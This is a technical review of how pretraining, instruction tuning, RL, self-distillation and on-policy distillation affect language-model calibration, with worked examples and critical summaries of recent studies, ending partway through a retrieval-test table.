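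Minimizing cross-entropy makes a model's probabilities match its training targets, whether or not those targets are correct. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives that misconception a probability of 0.7, even though it is false. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, because its answers don't follow the distribution of the pretraining data.

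A related problem is that most tokens in fine-tuning responses reflect style and phrasing. A model could learn exactly how often a helpful reply begins with "Sure" without learning how likely its answer is to be correct. Cross-entropy ties confidence to correctness only at tokens where the target depends on the truth, such as the letter of the correct option or a truthful "Yes" or "No" about whether an earlier answer was right. Training on a dataset without such tokens does not directly correct the model's confidence in its answers.

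The proportion of correct answers in training also has to match the proportion in use. Suppose 90% of the answers that a model learns to judge during training are correct, but only 60% are correct in use. Unless the model can tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones, it will give "Yes" a probability of about 0.9 when 0.6 would be accurate. The frequencies shift differently when the developer trains the model only on its own correct answers.

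### Memorizing a small dataset

The 70% example assumed that the model sees many similar questions and can't tell them apart. A model trained for several passes (epochs) over a small dataset can instead memorize the answer to each question. Each training question usually appears with a single answer, so the loss on it is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. After memorizing ten such questions, the model gives "yes" a probability near 1 on seven of them and near 0 on the other three.

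If the model answers a new question the way it answers whichever training question the new one happens to resemble, it will be almost certain of its answer but correct only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Maximum-likelihood training can therefore produce the same kind of overconfidence as RL.

Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers in 2017. Once a network classified almost all its training images correctly, further training could still lower the loss by making the network more confident. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on those images got worse.

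Pretraining mostly avoids this problem. Błasiok and colleagues point out that with a massive dataset, lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often kept training as long as accuracy improved. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the problem is more likely when a developer runs many epochs without watching the held-out loss.

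Some newer evidence from language models concerns ranking rather than calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) describes fine-tuning six models on translation, reading comprehension and math. It reports the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a confidence score picks out low-quality outputs. Random rejection gives 0 and a perfect ordering gives 1. In ten-epoch runs, the ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. Across 216 combinations of task, model and confidence score, it was lower after fine-tuning in 112 and higher in 104.

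This even split probably makes fine-tuning look more unpredictable than it is. The reported changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For BART-Base, a small older model, they are +0.626 and −0.638 on reading comprehension. High entropy means low confidence, so we would expect this pattern if the researchers didn't reverse the sign of the entropy before calculating the ratio. Average token probability on its own ranked outputs better after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 model-task pairs, and four of the five declines were in math.

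The effect of extra epochs is also less clear than it seems from the drop of 0.290. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports 110 declines between the first and last epochs, but only two were statistically significant.

### When instruction tuning makes calibration worse

Several comparisons have found that pretrained models are worse calibrated after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, the average ECE over all answer options was 0.062 for the pretrained versions and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned ones. Putting the question in the chat format that users normally see raised the instruction-tuned average to 0.220.

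*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that calibration also got worse in every language tested on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of the exam. These included languages that were unlikely to appear in the tuning data, so the overconfidence spreads well beyond the training examples. But developers often add preference training or RL before they release an instruction-tuned model, so neither comparison can show how much of the decline comes from supervised fine-tuning.

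Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They ran supervised fine-tuning alone on pretrained models and report that it significantly worsened calibration. The table shows the ECE on MMLU for three models after fine-tuning on each of three instruction datasets.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
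|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

For Mistral and Llama, calibration error was two to three times as high with the worst dataset as with the best. An ECE of 0.038 is low, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated. Gemma had a high error with all three datasets, which suggests that the choice of data doesn't fully explain the error.

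A second set of runs shows that ordinary fine-tuning made these models too confident. Huang and colleagues repeated the training with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct token from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. The ECE on MMLU fell in all nine cases. For Gemma with the Tulu 3 mixture, it fell from 0.341 to 0.020, while accuracy barely changed. If ordinary training had reached the true frequencies, label smoothing would have made the models underconfident and raised the ECE.

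Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the difference between the training data and the test. The model lowers its loss on instructions and replies, but they measure its calibration on exam questions. They cite a mathematical bound on a model's error on new data, which loosens as the model's internal features become more redundant. They also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning makes these features less diverse. The bound assumes that predictions are sums of separate functions of each feature and that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution. Neither assumption fits a language model well, so this part of the explanation is only suggestive.

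These findings are consistent with the theorem by Błasiok and colleagues, which guarantees calibration only on the data where the loss can't easily be improved. They are also compatible with the better result that Nakkiran and colleagues got with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers to open-ended questions, while Huang and colleagues used answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Instruction datasets consist largely of open-ended replies, so fine-tuning may do more to keep the first kind of confidence accurate than the second. The two groups also used different training data, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

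The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well calibrated the model is beforehand. A pretrained model already has a low loss on a wide range of text, so training it on a narrower dataset can easily make its calibration worse. A model that has been through RL may be much further from the right probabilities. The same dataset could reduce that model's overconfidence but still leave it less calibrated than the original pretrained model.

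## Can a model become calibrated by training on its own outputs?

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the distribution of answers in its training data, so whether it can repair calibration after RL depends on what that data contains. In self-distillation, a developer samples answers from the model and trains it on some or all of them, partly for convenience and partly to protect its accuracy. But these samples come from the same overconfident distribution that the developer wants to repair, so information about how often the model is right has to come from somewhere else, usually a grader that checks the answers.

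The result therefore depends on how the developer filters and labels the samples. Calculations below without a named source are the author's own.

### Training on every answer

Suppose a developer samples answers at temperature 1, meaning with exactly the probabilities the model gives them, and trains on all of them. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the distribution that produced the data, and it already does. The expected gradient is therefore zero:

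E[∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1 on a group of similar questions, but A is right only 60% of the time. Ten samples contain, on average, nine As, each of which raises A's logit in proportion to 0.1, and one B, which lowers it in proportion to 0.9. These updates cancel, so the model stays at 0.9. The true rate of 0.6 has no effect because the samples don't depend on which answers are correct.

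Repeating the process can make the model more confident by chance. Suppose each round draws n samples and trains the model until it matches their frequencies. The model's probability of A, q, stays at 0.9 on average, but the expected value of q(1 − q), which is zero when the model is certain, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With ten samples per round, only about 35% remains after ten rounds, and eventually the model gives the same answer every time.

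A different sampling temperature does change the target. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the odds of A over B, from 9 to 81, and training on those samples moves the model's probability of A from 0.9 to 0.988. A temperature of 2 gives odds of 3 and moves the probability to 0.75. Reaching 0.6 would take a temperature of about 5.4, but the developer could find this value only by checking answers against the truth. Such a high temperature would also turn long answers into nonsense, because the randomness applies to every token.

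Training on unlabeled samples can still improve one measure of a model's confidence by using another. If the agreement rate among a model's repeated answers is better calibrated than the confidence it states, a developer could train the model to state its agreement rate. The stated confidence would then be about as well calibrated as the agreement rate, but RL may already have made the agreement rate too high.

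### Keeping only the correct answers

Most self-distillation filters the model's samples before training on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the general procedure rejection sampling. The developer generates several answers to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model and fine-tunes the starting model on the best ones. In math and other tasks with checkable answers, a fixed rule can replace the reward model and keep only the correct answers.

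Filtering removes the incorrect answers from the model's old distribution and rescales the rest. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.2 to "It's Paris" and 0.3 to "Lyon". After filtering, the target probabilities are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The two correct wordings keep their relative probabilities, but the data no longer reflects the model's 30% error rate.

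*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states the general version of this result. Fine-tuning on positively rewarded answers minimizes the cross-entropy between the model and the sampling distribution weighted by reward. The paper lists the self-training methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

This is also what RL does with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two gradients, which, written as directions of improvement, are:

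Supervised fine-tuning: E[∇ log π(y\*|x)], with y\* taken from the dataset

Reinforcement learning: E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)], with y sampled from the model

If the dataset consists of the model's own correct samples, the first step of filtered fine-tuning is the same as an ordinary RL step, apart from its size. The fine-tuning and RL gradients both sum ∇ log π over the same correct answers, because wrong answers get a reward of 0 and drop out of the RL update.

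RL methods such as GRPO also lower the probability of wrong answers, but this doesn't change the average direction of the first training step. *SRFT* (2025), which describes a method for combining supervised and reinforcement training, splits RL with rewards of 1 and −1 into two parts. One raises the probability of correct answers, much as supervised fine-tuning does, and the other lowers the probability of wrong ones. When the samples are fresh from the current model, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, so the two parts have the same expected gradient. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar equivalence by assuming that correct and wrong solutions have opposite gradients at the steps where they differ, but the average result doesn't require that assumption.

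After the first step, filtered fine-tuning keeps the same target as long as the dataset doesn't change, while RL draws new samples from the updated model. If a developer repeatedly samples, filters and trains, the procedure becomes a form of RL and sharpens the model in the same way. *SRFT* reports that learning from self-generated answers quickly makes a model's outputs more deterministic, unlike learning from demonstrations.

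Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and the correct answer is "yes" for 70% of them and "no" for 30%. A calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the developer samples one answer per question and trains the model on only the correct ones, 49% of the samples are correct "yes" answers and 9% are correct "no" answers, so the share of "yes" in the training set is 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. Each round multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3. After four rounds, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.986, although "yes" is still correct for only 70% of the questions.

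### Why one correct answer per question can work

Training on correct answers can still calibrate a model if each question contributes exactly one. In the same example, the dataset would contain "yes" for 70% of the questions and "no" for 30%, whatever the model's confidence was beforehand. The model can't distinguish the "yes" questions from the "no" questions, so its loss is again lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, provided there are enough questions and few enough passes that it doesn't memorize the answers.

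The number of answers per question matters because it changes the quantity that training increases. Let a(x) be the model's probability of answering question x correctly. Keeping every correct sample initially increases the average of a(x), which is the usual 0/1 reward. Keeping one correct sample per question increases the average of log a(x), because

E[∇ log π(y|x), given that y is correct] = ∇a(x)/a(x) = ∇ log a(x)

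In the yes-or-no example, a(x) is q when "yes" is correct and 1 − q when "no" is correct. The average of log a(x) is therefore the negative cross-entropy on the correct labels, and cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. The average of a(x) is linear in q, so increasing it pushes q toward 1.

Multiple-choice datasets supply one correct label per question, which Xie and colleagues used for their classification tasks. A developer who relies on the model's own answers has to keep sampling until a correct one appears. If the developer stops after a fixed number of attempts, questions with no correct answer by then drop out. The table shows the share of "yes" in the resulting training set for a calibrated model and for one that RL has sharpened to 0.99.

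| Training set | Model starts at 0.70 | Model starts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct sample | 0.845 | 0.996 |
| First correct answer in up to 8 attempts | 0.712 | 0.968 |
| First correct answer in up to 100 attempts | 0.700 | 0.786 |
| Correct label for every question | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The sharpened model rarely answers "no". Where "no" is correct, it gives that answer at least once in eight attempts on only 7.7% of questions, and filtering removes the rest from the training data. Fine-tuning would lower its confidence in "yes" only from 0.99 to 0.968. Correct-only self-distillation therefore works worst on the most overconfident models.

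Open-ended questions that the model can't solve drop out of the training set in the same way. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions in 90% of its attempts, another 20 in 10% of its attempts, and the last 20 never, for an accuracy of 56%. Eight attempts per question would yield at least one correct answer to all or nearly all of the 60 easy questions and about 11 of the 20 hard ones. The training set would contain only correct answers, mostly to easy questions, and none to the 20 questions the model can't solve. Those 20 questions give GRPO no direct training signal either.

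Data containing only correct answers is even less useful for self-evaluation. "Yes" is always the right label, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for every answer.

### Labeling answers as right or wrong

A model can learn from its mistakes if the developer keeps them in the dataset and labels them as wrong. Each example then contains a question, an answer sampled from the model, a request to judge that answer, and the target "Yes" or "No". The developer trains the model only on this last word, so it doesn't learn to repeat the wrong answers.

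The loss is lowest when the probability of "Yes" equals the share of correct answers among cases the model does not distinguish. If RL has left the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 for a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the "No" labels lower that probability toward 0.6.

Of the training sets considered so far, this one repairs self-evaluation most directly, because log loss on correctness is a proper scoring rule for the probability we want to calibrate, which is the model's estimate that its answer is correct. The information about correctness comes from the grader that labels the answers. The training doesn't act directly on the probabilities of the answers, so answer-token confidence and agreement among samples may not change.

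The proportion of correct answers in the training data still has to match the proportion the model gets right in use. A set split evenly between correct and incorrect answers teaches the model that half of its answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers for their self-evaluation training, but they don't give the proportions.

Suppose a model can sort its answers only into those that look sound and those that look doubtful, and that 80% of its correct answers look sound but 20% of its wrong answers do too. In a training set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, 80% of the sound-looking answers and 20% of the doubtful-looking ones are correct, so the model learns to report 80% and 20% confidence. If 90% of its answers are correct in use, both confidences are too low.

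| Appearance of the answer | Share of answers in use | Confidence learned | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 74% | 0.80 | 0.973 |
| Doubtful | 26% | 0.20 | 0.692 |

The ECE is 0.74 × 0.173 + 0.26 × 0.492 = 0.256, and the model is underconfident in both groups. If it couldn't distinguish sound answers from doubtful ones, it would assign every answer a confidence of 0.5 and have an ECE of 0.4. A model trained on data with 90% correct answers and used where only 50% are correct would instead be overconfident, with an ECE of 0.333.

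In both cases, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.8, and the model's odds are off by a constant factor. Moving from 50% to 90% correct multiplies the true odds of every answer by 9, so adding log 9, or about 2.2, to the logit of "Yes" would correct the first model exactly. This works only if the developer knows the accuracy in use and correct and wrong answers each look the same as they did in training.

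A simpler solution is to sample answers the way the deployed model will and keep them in their natural proportions. The questions should also be new to the model, because its accuracy may be higher on questions it was trained on during RL than on the ones users will ask. If a developer trains the answers and the self-evaluation together, the labels become outdated as the model's accuracy changes.

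### Learning from a better-informed teacher

The training text can also come from another model, called the teacher. The student then learns the teacher's confidence along with its answers. If a calibrated teacher is right 90% of the time and writes that it is 90% confident, a student trained on its text will tend to write 90% as well. If the student is right only 60% of the time, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

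In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for the tokens at each step. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher can be a stronger model or the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how confident the student becomes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimizes D(teacher‖student), while on-policy distillation usually minimizes D(student‖teacher). Suppose a teacher that has seen the solution gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the questions where "yes" is correct 70% of the time. D(teacher‖student) is lowest when the student's probability of "yes" is the average of the teacher's probabilities, which is 0.696. D(student‖teacher) is lowest when the student's logit for "yes" is the average of the teacher's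 logits, which gives a probability of 0.863. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 instead, the first result barely changes but the second rises to 0.941.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) blame this mismatch in information for the overconfidence they find after on-policy distillation. They prove three propositions about a teacher with access to extra information:

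- No function of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best estimate a student can make is its own success rate.
- The extra information makes the teacher's distribution over answers more concentrated than the student's.
- If developers choose extra information that helps, the teacher's success rate is on average higher than the student's, so its confidence is too optimistic a target.

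The third proposition explains overconfidence most clearly. The first relies on the teacher and student having the same average success rate, but the teacher's is higher when the extra information helps it answer. The second doesn't by itself imply a sharper student. In the example above, ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an almost certain teacher left the student close to calibrated, while training with the reverse divergence made it overconfident.

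### What distillation did to stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods in which a model acts as its own teacher. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), it contains a successful answer that the student just produced. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The models wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer.

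Both methods raised accuracy but left the models severely overconfident. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of the chemistry questions correctly, while its stated confidence averaged 97.2%. On tool use, its accuracy was 67.6% and its average confidence was 99.6%.

Zhang and colleagues say that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their own figures don't quite support that. Average confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and method, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed in every case. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, the gap fell from 58.7 percentage points before training to 48.1 after SDFT and 12.9 after SDPO. Distillation therefore reduced overconfidence that was mostly there already, but didn't remove it.

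They also report that miscalibration persists as models become more capable. On the same chemistry questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 1.000 but was right 57.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the twelve large models they tested, was right 83.8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 0.838, with an ECE of 0.027. The models' developers used different and partly undisclosed training methods, so the comparison can't show that distillation causes the overconfidence.

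### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose, Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but changes the confidence it passes on. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The student answers the question several times without extra information, eight by default.
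2. A checker grades the answers. If five of eight are correct, the estimated success rate is 0.625.
3. The software takes another answer from the student and replaces its stated confidence with 0.625. It makes the same replacement in the solution shown to the teacher.
4. The student trains on the revised text with the usual distillation loss.

The researchers regularly resample from the current model, so the targets rise as the student improves and the labels don't become outdated. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B.

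| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry confidence | Chemistry ECE | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use confidence | Tool-use ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 | 70.6% | 0.699 | 0.228 |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.973 | 0.298 |
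| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 0.770 | 0.141 | 70.9% | 0.652 | 0.133 |

CaOPD lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all four comparisons, and also for Olmo, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it only partly corrected calibration. With SDPO on chemistry, ECE fell only from 0.157 to 0.141. With SDFT on tool use, ECE was still 0.228 even though average confidence (69.9%) nearly matched accuracy (70.6%). Confidence must have been too high for some answers and too low for others, and these errors canceled in the average.

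Several of the repaired models were underconfident. Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT and CaOPD answered half the chemistry questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was 0.382. Zhang and colleagues also say that a 0.6-billion-parameter model's confidence of roughly 0.3 reflects its limitations, but its accuracy was about 58%. One possible cause is that they estimated success rates from answers sampled at temperature 1 and tested the models at temperature 0.6, where accuracy is often higher. This would be the same kind of error as training a model on answers of which 50% are correct and deploying it where 90% are correct.

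The number of attempts per question also mattered. The models stayed overconfident with one to four attempts, and calibration improved little beyond eight. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a single attempt, every target is either 0 or 1, so the model never trains on a value in between.

Binary targets suit "Yes" and "No" labels but not written confidence, because we read the confidence differently. In self-evaluation, a model trained on 60% "Yes" labels gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, and we use that probability as the confidence. If a model instead learns to write "1.0" 60% of the time and "0.0" otherwise, its probabilities contain the same information, but the user sees only the number it writes. If the software picks the more likely number, the user always sees 1.0. When the target is the fraction correct over eight attempts, the most common target for a question the model solves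 60% of the time is 0.625.

CaOPD gives every answer to the same question the same target. If the model solves a question in half its attempts, the target is 0.5 for both the right and the wrong answers. The model can learn from this which questions are hard, but not directly which of its answers to a question are wrong. It could learn both from "Yes" and "No" labels, because they apply to individual answers.

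Zhang and colleagues measure ranking by the probability that a correct answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. This score counts ties as zero, while AUROC counts them as one half, so a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 scores 0 instead of 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the score was 0.085 with SDFT alone and 0.555 with CaOPD. Adding half the share of ties gives an AUROC of at most 0.54 with SDFT alone and between 0.555 and 0.78 with CaOPD. CaOPD did improve ranking, but AUROC may have risen by much less than the paper's score.

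### How far the repair carries over

CaOPD also improved calibration outside the training domain, but much more in one test than in the other. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, the ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT alone. When they trained it on chemistry and tested it on tool use, the ECEs were 0.307 and 0.329. In the second test, the CaOPD model's average confidence was still 95.4%, while its accuracy was 64.7%. They interpret the first result as evidence that the model learned a general skill of judging its own uncertainty, but the second suggests that much of what it learned was specific to chemistry.

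They also tried comparing the student's answers with the informed teacher's answer instead of using the checker. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT, this raised ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. But the teacher in these runs had seen a reference solution, so the training still relied on outside information about which answers were correct.

The success of CaOPD doesn't fully confirm the explanation based on mismatched information. In the tool-use runs with SDFT, the solution shown to the teacher ended with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher could have copied. CaOPD replaced the confidence number in both the teacher's prompt and the student's answer. A run that kept the worked solution but removed the number would help separate the effect of knowing the solution from that of seeing a confident example.

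### When the correction barely reaches the student

Even a teacher with well-calibrated probabilities might not correct an overconfident student. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, studied a common version of the method that compares the student and teacher only on the tokens the student samples. The update to a sampled token's logit is proportional to

(log p_T − log p_S)(1 − p_S)

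Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. If the student gives the token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the logit moves down by only 0.007 per unit of learning rate. The update is this small because the factor 1 − p_S shrinks as the student becomes more confident.

Cao and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The student gave about 72% of its sampled tokens a probability above 0.9, but these tokens received only about 2.4% of the total gradient. The researchers then switched to a loss whose update is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's (p_T − p_S), which is −0.49 in the example. The high-probability tokens' share of the gradient rose to about 46.5%, and average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 44.4% to 51.8%.

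The new loss also moved many tokens out of the highest confidence range. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Cao and colleagues measured confidence as the share of eight sampled answers that agreed. ECE was lower than with the standard loss, though higher accuracy may explain some of the improvement. The new loss transfers the teacher's uncertainty more effectively, but this would include any overconfidence the teacher has.

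## What happened when post-RL fine-tuning was tried on Qwen3-4B?

Xie and colleagues at Amazon ran the most direct test of supervised fine-tuning after RL. It cut Qwen3-4B's average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. An equally long run of further RL on the same data left ECE at 0.135 and AUROC at 0.809. Fine-tuning therefore repaired calibration on the tasks it covered, but it is less clear which part of the recipe produced the improvement, or whether RL had caused the poor calibration in this model.

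### The training recipe

Four of the seven tasks are classification: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), AG News (sorting articles into four topics), CommonsenseQA (questions with five options) and HellaSwag (choosing which of four endings completes a text). The other three need free-form answers. They are GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and two versions of TriviaQA, one answered from memory and one with up to five retrieved documents. Xie and colleagues built the training data and trained the model as follows:

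1. They took 5,000 questions per task from the training splits, 35,000 in all.
2. For classification, they used the dataset's own labels as targets.
3. For GSM8K, they sampled several worked solutions from Qwen3-4B and kept the first with the right final answer. For TriviaQA, they sampled until an answer contained one of the reference answers.
4. For self-evaluation, they mixed correct and incorrect answers that the model had produced to GSM8K and TriviaQA questions, with "Yes" or "No" as the target.
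5. They trained for 1,600 steps with 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The model trained on 51,200 examples, or at most about one and a half passes over the data, so it had little chance to memorize the data. Keeping one correct answer per question also avoids most of the sharpening that comes from training on every correct sample.

The GRPO and DPO runs started from the same model and also lasted 1,600 steps. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt and gave each one, including the "Yes" and "No" judgments, a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, which is too small to preserve much of the model's uncertainty. DPO used the fine-tuning targets as its preferred answers. The rejected answers were random wrong labels for classification and self-evaluation, and empty strings for GSM8K and TriviaQA.

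### Normalized confidence

In symbols, the normalized confidence in a label y for a classification question x is

ĉ(y|x) = c(y|x) / Σ c(y′|x)

Here c(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the label's tokens, and the sum runs over all valid labels. Self-evaluation uses the same formula with "Yes" and "No" as the labels. The software reads only the 20 most likely tokens and assigns all others a probability of zero.

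Normalizing raised the original model's average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.806 without any training. The starting figures already include this gain, so it isn't counted as an effect of fine-tuning.

### Results by type of confidence

The seven-task averages combine two of the four confidence measures, answer-token confidence for classification and self-evaluation confidence for free-form answers. The table also shows separate averages of Xie and colleagues' results for each measure.

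| Measure | Original | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| ECE, classification | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| ECE, self-evaluation | 0.161 | 0.049 | 0.131 | 0.114 |
| AUROC, all seven tasks | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| AUROC, classification | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| AUROC, self-evaluation | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.777 |

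Supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE and raised AUROC on every task. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.014. Each bin holds only about 122 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 from sampling noise, and the test can't detect any remaining calibration error.

### Where confidence and accuracy still differ

TriviaQA from memory is the hardest of the seven tasks, and it shows the shape of the errors best. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal bins, with these results:

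| Bin | Original: accuracy | Original: confidence | SFT: accuracy | SFT: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.119 | 0.144 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.977 | 0.233 | 0.312 | 0.302 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.444 | 0.011 |
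| 6 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| 7 | 0.738 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.795 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from 0.011 to 0.959 between a bin with 44% accuracy and one with 67%. A 0/1 reward for self-evaluation should produce this kind of jump at 50% accuracy. The original model's confidence jumps earlier, between 24% and 34% accuracy, so it assigns near-certain confidence to many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

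The fine-tuned model's confidence rises gradually with accuracy, but fine-tuning slightly overcorrected the sharpening, so the scores are now not extreme enough. Confidence is 7 to 9 percentage points too high in the four lowest bins and 3 to 5 points too low in the four highest. Dividing the model's logits by about 0.7 would make its scores more extreme and, if we treat each bin as a single point, reduce the TriviaQA ECE from 0.050 to roughly 0.017.

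Confidence is also too low in every HellaSwag bin, by up to 9 points. On TriviaQA with retrieved documents, confidence is 8 to 9 points too high in the two lowest bins and 3 to 8 points too low in the other eight. On GSM8K, the model is clearly overconfident only in the lowest bin, where confidence is 73.6% and accuracy is 68%.

Confidence on GSM8K may be low because the self-evaluation data contained a larger share of wrong answers than the model gives in use. This can't explain the HellaSwag result, where the targets were ordinary dataset labels, or the errors in both directions on TriviaQA.

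### Did GRPO and DPO make calibration worse?

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE on all seven tasks. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it by 0.021. Nearly all of DPO's decline came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. These results mostly contradict the abstract, where Xie and colleagues state that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability".

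The researchers explain the lower ECE as a by-product of better accuracy. That fits the classification tasks but not TriviaQA from memory, where GRPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while raising accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This task accounts for a third of GRPO's total reduction in ECE.

The per-bin figures for TriviaQA suggest instead that GRPO moved the jump in confidence closer to 50% accuracy, so the model stopped being certain of answers that were probably wrong. Its average confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.50, slightly below its accuracy of 54%. More than 60% of its remaining ECE comes from bins where confidence is too low. The model is not overconfident overall, but its confidence scores are still far too extreme.

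The DPO model's errors cancel even more clearly. On TriviaQA, its average confidence and accuracy were both about 53%, but its ECE was 0.172. It gave almost no confidence to answers in its four lowest bins, which were right 14% to 27% of the time, and full confidence to those in its top five bins, which were right 62% to 90% of the time.

GRPO lowered average AUROC for classification from 0.795 to 0.778, mostly because of AG News, but raised it for self-evaluation from 0.822 to 0.851. Rewarding correct judgments seems to have helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the reward pushed its confidence toward 0 and 1.

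### The retrieval test

Xie and colleagues also ran their TriviaQA retrieval test on the fine-tuned model to check whether better calibration helps a system decide when to look things up. After each lookup, the model answers again and the system returns the answer with higher confidence. The researchers measured gains in percentage points of accuracy over the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Threshold | Questions with retrieval | Gain |
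|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.86 |
| Original | 0.10 | 25.0% | 9.09 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.62 |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.77 |
| SFT | 0.10 | 1.6% | 0.76 |
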